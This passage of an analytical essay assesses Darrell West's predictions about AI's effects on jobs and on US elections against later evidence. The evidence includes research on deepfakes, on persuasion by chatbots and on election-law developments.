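At the launch in 2018, West had pointed to different sectors, citing a Pew Research Center survey in which the public expected the greatest job losses in hospitality, retail and finance, and relatively small ones in health care and education. He added that health care and education had always been slow to innovate, so technology would probably affect them less. He also expected women to be at risk because they held many entry-level jobs. Kinder made a fuller case about low-skilled workers, such as cashiers and fast-food staff, and about older women in clerical jobs.

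By 2025, West's examples of occupations that would change included two from the sectors he had expected technology to affect least: radiologists, who work in health care, and academics, who review literature and analyse data. He also named lawyers, software engineers and taxi drivers, among others. He still thought routine and administrative jobs were being automated. He had begun adding professionals to his list by 2020, when he mentioned radiologists alongside entry-level workers.

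Part of this shift was a sensible response to events. Generative AI works with text and images, so it reached office work quickly, while driverless trucks were still rare. For health care, though, West's 2018 forecast has held up better than his later example, since the sector supplied much of American job growth in 2025. The reason he gave was less convincing, because radiology departments adopted AI early and still could not find enough staff. An ageing population that needs more care is a likelier explanation for the growth.

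West has raised the same concern since 2018, when he said new jobs would certainly appear but many workers would lack the skills for them. In 2020 he called this mismatch his greatest worry, ahead of job losses, and told Fitch that workers would need significant new skills at ages 30, 40, 50 and 60. In 2025 he again asked whether people who lost their jobs to AI would qualify for the new ones.

It is hard to know which skills to teach workers who retrain. At the 2018 launch West said of the new jobs that "anything involving data is guaranteed", and in 2020 he expected data analytics to be in very high demand. He later told CNN that AI could do data analysis. A worker who followed his earlier advice might have retrained for work that AI does well, much like the people who had learned to code. This may strengthen his case for lifelong learning, since skills are going out of date as quickly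 as he expected. But it makes retraining a less dependable remedy than he suggested, because even he could not tell seven years ahead which skills would last.

### How soon AI would become dangerous

The boldest claim about timing in the July 2020 podcast was about malevolent robots. According to the transcript, Allen said "it will be generations before humans actually have to worry" about them, because AI would take a long time to develop.

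The forecast comes from the same answer as the line about policy being "the crucial factor", where the transcriber may have mixed up the two men. The transcript of the August event seems to contain a similar mistake, since two long answers in a row appear under Allen's name and the second begins "Let me come in behind this as well". It is still unclear who made the forecast, so it should not count against West unless the recording shows that he did.

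Whoever said "generations" probably expected much slower progress than there has been. The word implies at least fifty years, or 2070 at the earliest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development substantially. Its forecasters gave AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

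Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happened this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predicting events) said 2047, both only about one generation after the podcast.

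These are forecasts about ability, and a very capable AI need not be malevolent. But the speaker's reason for not worrying was that AI would take a long time to develop, and that reason has weakened considerably since 2020. People would also need to start worrying some years before such a system existed to do anything about it. The remark can't yet be judged right or wrong, but it already looks like a poor guide to when precautions were needed.

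## AI and the 2024 elections

In April 2023 the Republican National Committee (RNC) answered Joe Biden's announcement that he would run again with an AI-generated video of a ruined America. West took the video as a sign of what was coming. In the 2023 essay that Brookings published, his argument ran roughly like this:

1. Campaigns would use generative AI to respond to events within minutes.
2. AI would search commercial data for the few undecided voters, 6 percent in a poll he cited, and give them the exact message that would win them over.
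3. Anyone could make convincing fakes, without technical skill or a job at a troll farm.
4. No law required people to disclose that they had used AI, so voters would not be able to tell real material from fake.
5. The election might come down to tens of thousands of voters in a few states, so a small nudge "could end up being decisive".

West hedged much of this with "may", "likely" and "could". In August 2024, he asked in CNN's *AI, Disinformation, and the 2024 Election* (2024) whether, if the race came down to 50,000 votes in two or three states, people would be making up their minds based on false narratives. That April, Hetzner's *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* (2024) had reported the same fear from two political consultants.

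West was right that fakes would be easy to make. There is little evidence that AI won over undecided voters in 2024, and none that it changed the result.

### Fast replies and undecided voters

The RNC video was weaker evidence of AI's speed than West thought. He inferred from its timing that the party had simply asked a program to make it, but Biden's announcement was expected, and the party could have prepared the video weeks earlier.

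Foreign influence campaigns are a better example. US intelligence officials said in September 2024 that AI had made these campaigns faster but had not changed how their operators developed them (The Washington Times, 2024). Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, similarly wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that covert networks had made only "incremental" gains from generative AI.

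In January 2024, West repeated the forecast about undecided voters. In Katie Couric Media's *How A.I. Could Sway the 2024 Election*, he said campaigns would use AI to target these voters and to work out which issues could persuade them. It is hard to know how often campaigns did this, because only the recipients see microtargeted messages.

Experiments are a better test of whether AI-tailored messages would have worked. Lisa Argyle and her colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of persuasive AI, including messages customised to the reader and interactive conversations, with a single generic message. All of them changed people's attitudes, but they found no evidence that customising the message made it much more persuasive. A campaign would still gain from knowing who the undecided voters were, but it would gain much less from the "exact message" that West expected AI to write for them.

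### Fakes with and without AI

Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters began receiving phone calls in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls went to as many as 25,000 people, according to Carr and Köhler of the Munich Security Conference. Political consultant Steve Kramer admitted commissioning them and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden, who was not on the ballot, won easily with write-in votes.

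The robocall supports West's claim that convincing fakes had become easy to make. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide that the magazine *WIRED* had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out what he typed. For the other 39 cases, they estimated that similar content would never have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", misleading material made without AI, were seven times as common as AI content in misinformation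 about the US election.

Other researchers also found few cases. The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, collected about 46,000 news articles and identified 19 prominent incidents, 11 of which involved generative AI. It quoted West's essay, without naming him, as an example of fears it considered unfounded. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases in the UK general election and 11 in the French and EU elections together, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*. They found more in the United States but called the volume "still relatively moderate", according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. Clegg reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms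 during major elections.

These counts don't measure how much AI material voters saw. Journalists notice the famous cases, and fact-checkers can't label a fake they haven't detected. Meta also had an interest in reporting that its safeguards had worked. Its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the US candidates and President Biden in the month before the election, which shows that many people were trying to make them.

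Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, argue that there is too little data to settle the debate. They worked with the American Association of Political Consultants to build an archive of AI use in campaigns, but consultants sent them very little. Meta and Google labelled AI content in political advertisements but omitted the labels from the data researchers could download, so the team had to search the advertisements by hand. They ended up with 71 examples.

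Their caution is reasonable, but West had predicted a "Wild West of campaign claims and counter-claims", and fakes on that scale should have left more evidence than a few dozen well-known cases.

### The 50,000 votes

The 2024 election was not as close as West's scenario required. Kamala Harris's shortest route to victory was to win Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, which she lost by about 29,000, 80,000 and 120,000 votes. No two of the close states would have been enough. The combined margin was about 230,000 votes, compared with 43,000 in the three states that decided the 2020 election. About 115,000 Trump voters in those three states would have had to switch to Harris, more than twice West's figure of 50,000, even if he meant people changing sides.

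The condition in West's forecast was not met. His scenario fits the House of Representatives better, since Republicans kept their majority by about 7,300 votes across three districts. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Sam Stockwell told a committee of the British Parliament in January 2025 that false content was more likely to affect small contests, where voters may be more open-minded and there are fewer fact-checkers. There is no evidence that deepfakes decided any of the three House races, but if AI does decide an election, it may well be one that gets little attention outside its district.

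In Brookings' *Election night disinformation risks* (2024), published a week before the vote, West also predicted "an avalanche of fake claims" about mail ballots, slow counts and illegal voting once the polls closed, and said the result could take several days. News organisations called the race by the next morning. In Axios' *Measuring disinformation in elections is becoming outdated*, one security expert called the foreign disinformation around election day "a nothing burger" and gave officials some credit for that. Fake FBI videos about election fraud drew fewer than 7,000 views. Several of West's warnings assumed that Trump would be losing or the count would be slow, so the quick result removed much of the reason to spread such claims.

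### The verdict of 7 November

Two days after the election, West published his own assessment, Brookings' *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024). He acknowledged that inflation, border security and unhappiness with Biden had helped Trump win, but he said that false stories had also succeeded in shaping the campaign. He gave five main examples, none of which depended on AI:

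| Example | How people made or spread it | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio | A local rumour that Trump repeated in a televised debate | Supporters made AI images to illustrate it |
| Hurricane aid going to undocumented immigrants | Politicians and social media users repeated the claim | None needed |
| Harris in a swimsuit hugging Jeffrey Epstein | Users shared a fake picture | Useful, but ordinary photo editing could do the same |
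| Tim Walz abusing a student | A man in a video posed as a former student | Probably none |
| A Haitian voting in two Georgia counties | A Russian operation staged a video with a false Haitian | None needed |

West called the Walz video "AI-generated" in October. But according to the Abundance Institute, several experts consulted by the *Washington Post* thought it more likely showed an actor. In November West dropped the description and wrote only of a "supposed case".

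West attributed the spread of the stories mainly to social media, memes, mainstream news outlets, influencers and the candidates themselves, rather than to AI. The Turing researchers found much the same when they tracked three well-known deepfakes. A parody video of Harris reached its peak after Elon Musk shared it, and news organisations helped spread another fake by reporting on it.

West's evidence that the stories changed people's minds came from polls. Voters viewed the border, crime and the economy very negatively, while official figures looked better, and he took the gap as a sign that false claims had influenced them. But voters could have been unhappy about prices and the border without believing anything false. Inflation had fallen, but prices were still about 20 percent higher than when Biden took office. Border Patrol apprehensions at the Mexican border had reached 2.2 million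 in 2022, more than double the highest year of Trump's first term, before falling sharply in 2024.

West also misread one of his own statistics when he said native-born Americans committed crimes at three times the rate of immigrants. His figures were 1,100 per 100,000 people for the native-born, 800 for legal immigrants and 400 for undocumented immigrants, so the threefold difference is roughly right only for the undocumented.

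West had been more careful a month earlier. When the host of Brookings' *How do artificial intelligence and disinformation impact elections?* (2024) asked how a social scientist could measure the effect of disinformation on past elections, West replied that "we don't really have the data or the measurement instruments" to be definitive. He then pointed to polls in which 30 to 50 percent of Americans held false beliefs. Such polls can show that many people believe something untrue, but not where they got the belief or whether it changed their vote, and his November article didn't solve that problem.

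Nelson and West (2024), in *Foreign influence operations in the 2024 elections*, cited a poll in which 58 percent of Americans said AI-generated news had already deceived them. Such a poll can't measure how many people were actually deceived, because people can report only the deceptions they later discovered, or think they discovered.

### Whether fakes matter if they don't change votes

Kapoor and Narayanan make a broader argument against West's forecast. They say AI makes false stories easier to produce but doesn't make it easier to get people to see them, and that people mostly accept stories that fit what they already think. More fakes would then compete for the attention of the same partisans. Stockwell likewise found that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

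West is closer to this view than his 2023 essay suggests. In *Lies That Kill*, he and Kamarck argue that organised groups spread falsehoods for profit or political advantage, on subjects from public health to race relations. He said in the October podcast that the book has examples from across the political spectrum, and that people's readiness to believe terrible things about their opponents was a bigger problem than the liars. His remedies included digital literacy, stricter moderation by social media companies and international agreements against information warfare. He differs from Kapoor and Narayanan mainly in thinking that a fake could reach millions of people within minutes, too fast for fact-checkers.

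A false story can do harm without measurably moving votes, and this is the best reply to the critics. After the Springfield rumour spread, the city received dozens of bomb threats. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that Harris had used AI to fake the crowd at one of her rallies, which he could do because people knew such fakes were possible. Stockwell reported that in Britain people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, and that some voters were unsure whether what they saw online was real. In the podcast, West said the worst effect of disinformation was that it turned people against one another and destroyed the trust that democracy needs.

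That claim has held up better than his forecast of a tipped election, but warnings about AI may themselves be adding to the distrust. Stockwell describes a British candidate who was abused online because people wrongly thought he was an AI invention, and he blames exaggerated talk about AI for creating the conditions for such theories. West's prediction that voters would find it "impossible" to tell real appeals from fake ones is arguably an example of such talk.

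### Persuasion by chatbot

Since 2024, the strongest evidence for West's general worry has come from experiments in which people talk with chatbots. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes one from late summer 2024, in which more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot campaigning for Trump or Harris. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump bot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

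Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people including professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants discussed British policy issues by text with the AI or a person, and rated their agreement before and after. AI moved them 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

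AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This supports West's fear that people would make up their minds based on false information, although he was thinking mostly of fake pictures, videos and targeted messages.

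A campaign would still have to get people to talk to its chatbot. David Rand, who worked on the 2024 experiment, calls this "a high bar to clear" in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Suppose, generously, that 4 in every 100 Harris supporters who had such a chat had switched to Trump. Almost three million of her supporters in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania would have needed to have one to produce the 115,000 switches that separated the candidates there. AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in Hackenburg's follow-up five to ten months later.

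Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't chosen to have a political argument. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

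One point could still matter in a close race. Trump won Wisconsin by only 0.9 points, and a company whose chatbot has millions of daily users could reach far more people than a campaign could. But changing someone's view on an economic policy doesn't necessarily change their vote, and the company would have to keep up the persuasion for weeks without anyone exposing it.

### The 2026 midterms and the law

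Two years later, campaigns were using AI much more, as West had expected. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June that the midterms would be the first elections in which deepfakes played a significant role. In Texas, a Republican group paid six figures for a campaign with a deepfake of the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico in a dress, singing about transgender children. In Kentucky, an advertisement showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen. Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, used AI to make her crowd look bigger.

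West's forecast that AI would become a normal part of campaign advertising came true later than he expected. The best-known examples came from campaigns and well-funded political groups, not from the ordinary citizens he thought AI would empower. Many were too absurd to fool anyone, though Crockett's crowd could have fooled people.

It is much less clear that AI changed votes. Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency had access to the technology.

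West was right in 2023 that no federal rule required campaigns to disclose their use of AI, but he overstated this when he said nobody had to. Texas had outlawed political deepfake videos in 2019, and California had banned unlabeled ones shortly before elections. By the time R Street Institute published *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, 20 states had laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of them enacted in 2024. Most required a label. A federal judge suspended one of California's stricter new laws because it might violate the First Amendment. West had anticipated this obstacle, writing that judges had long protected candidates' right to speak falsely. In April 2026 most state laws still required only disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

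West said on the October 2024 podcast that Congress was likely to pass a law on disclosure or on the harm from deepfakes "in the very near future". The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, which covers one harm he had mentioned to CNN, fake nude images of female politicians. But it doesn't require campaigns to label AI advertisements, and in June 2026 Democrats were still planning a law to restrict them.

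West had expected the two parties to cooperate because each feared that the other would use AI against it. By 2026 candidates in both parties were using AI, which gave them a reason not to change the rules. Democrats had said they would pursue restrictions if they won big in November. They won, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, and Trump could veto any bill it passes.
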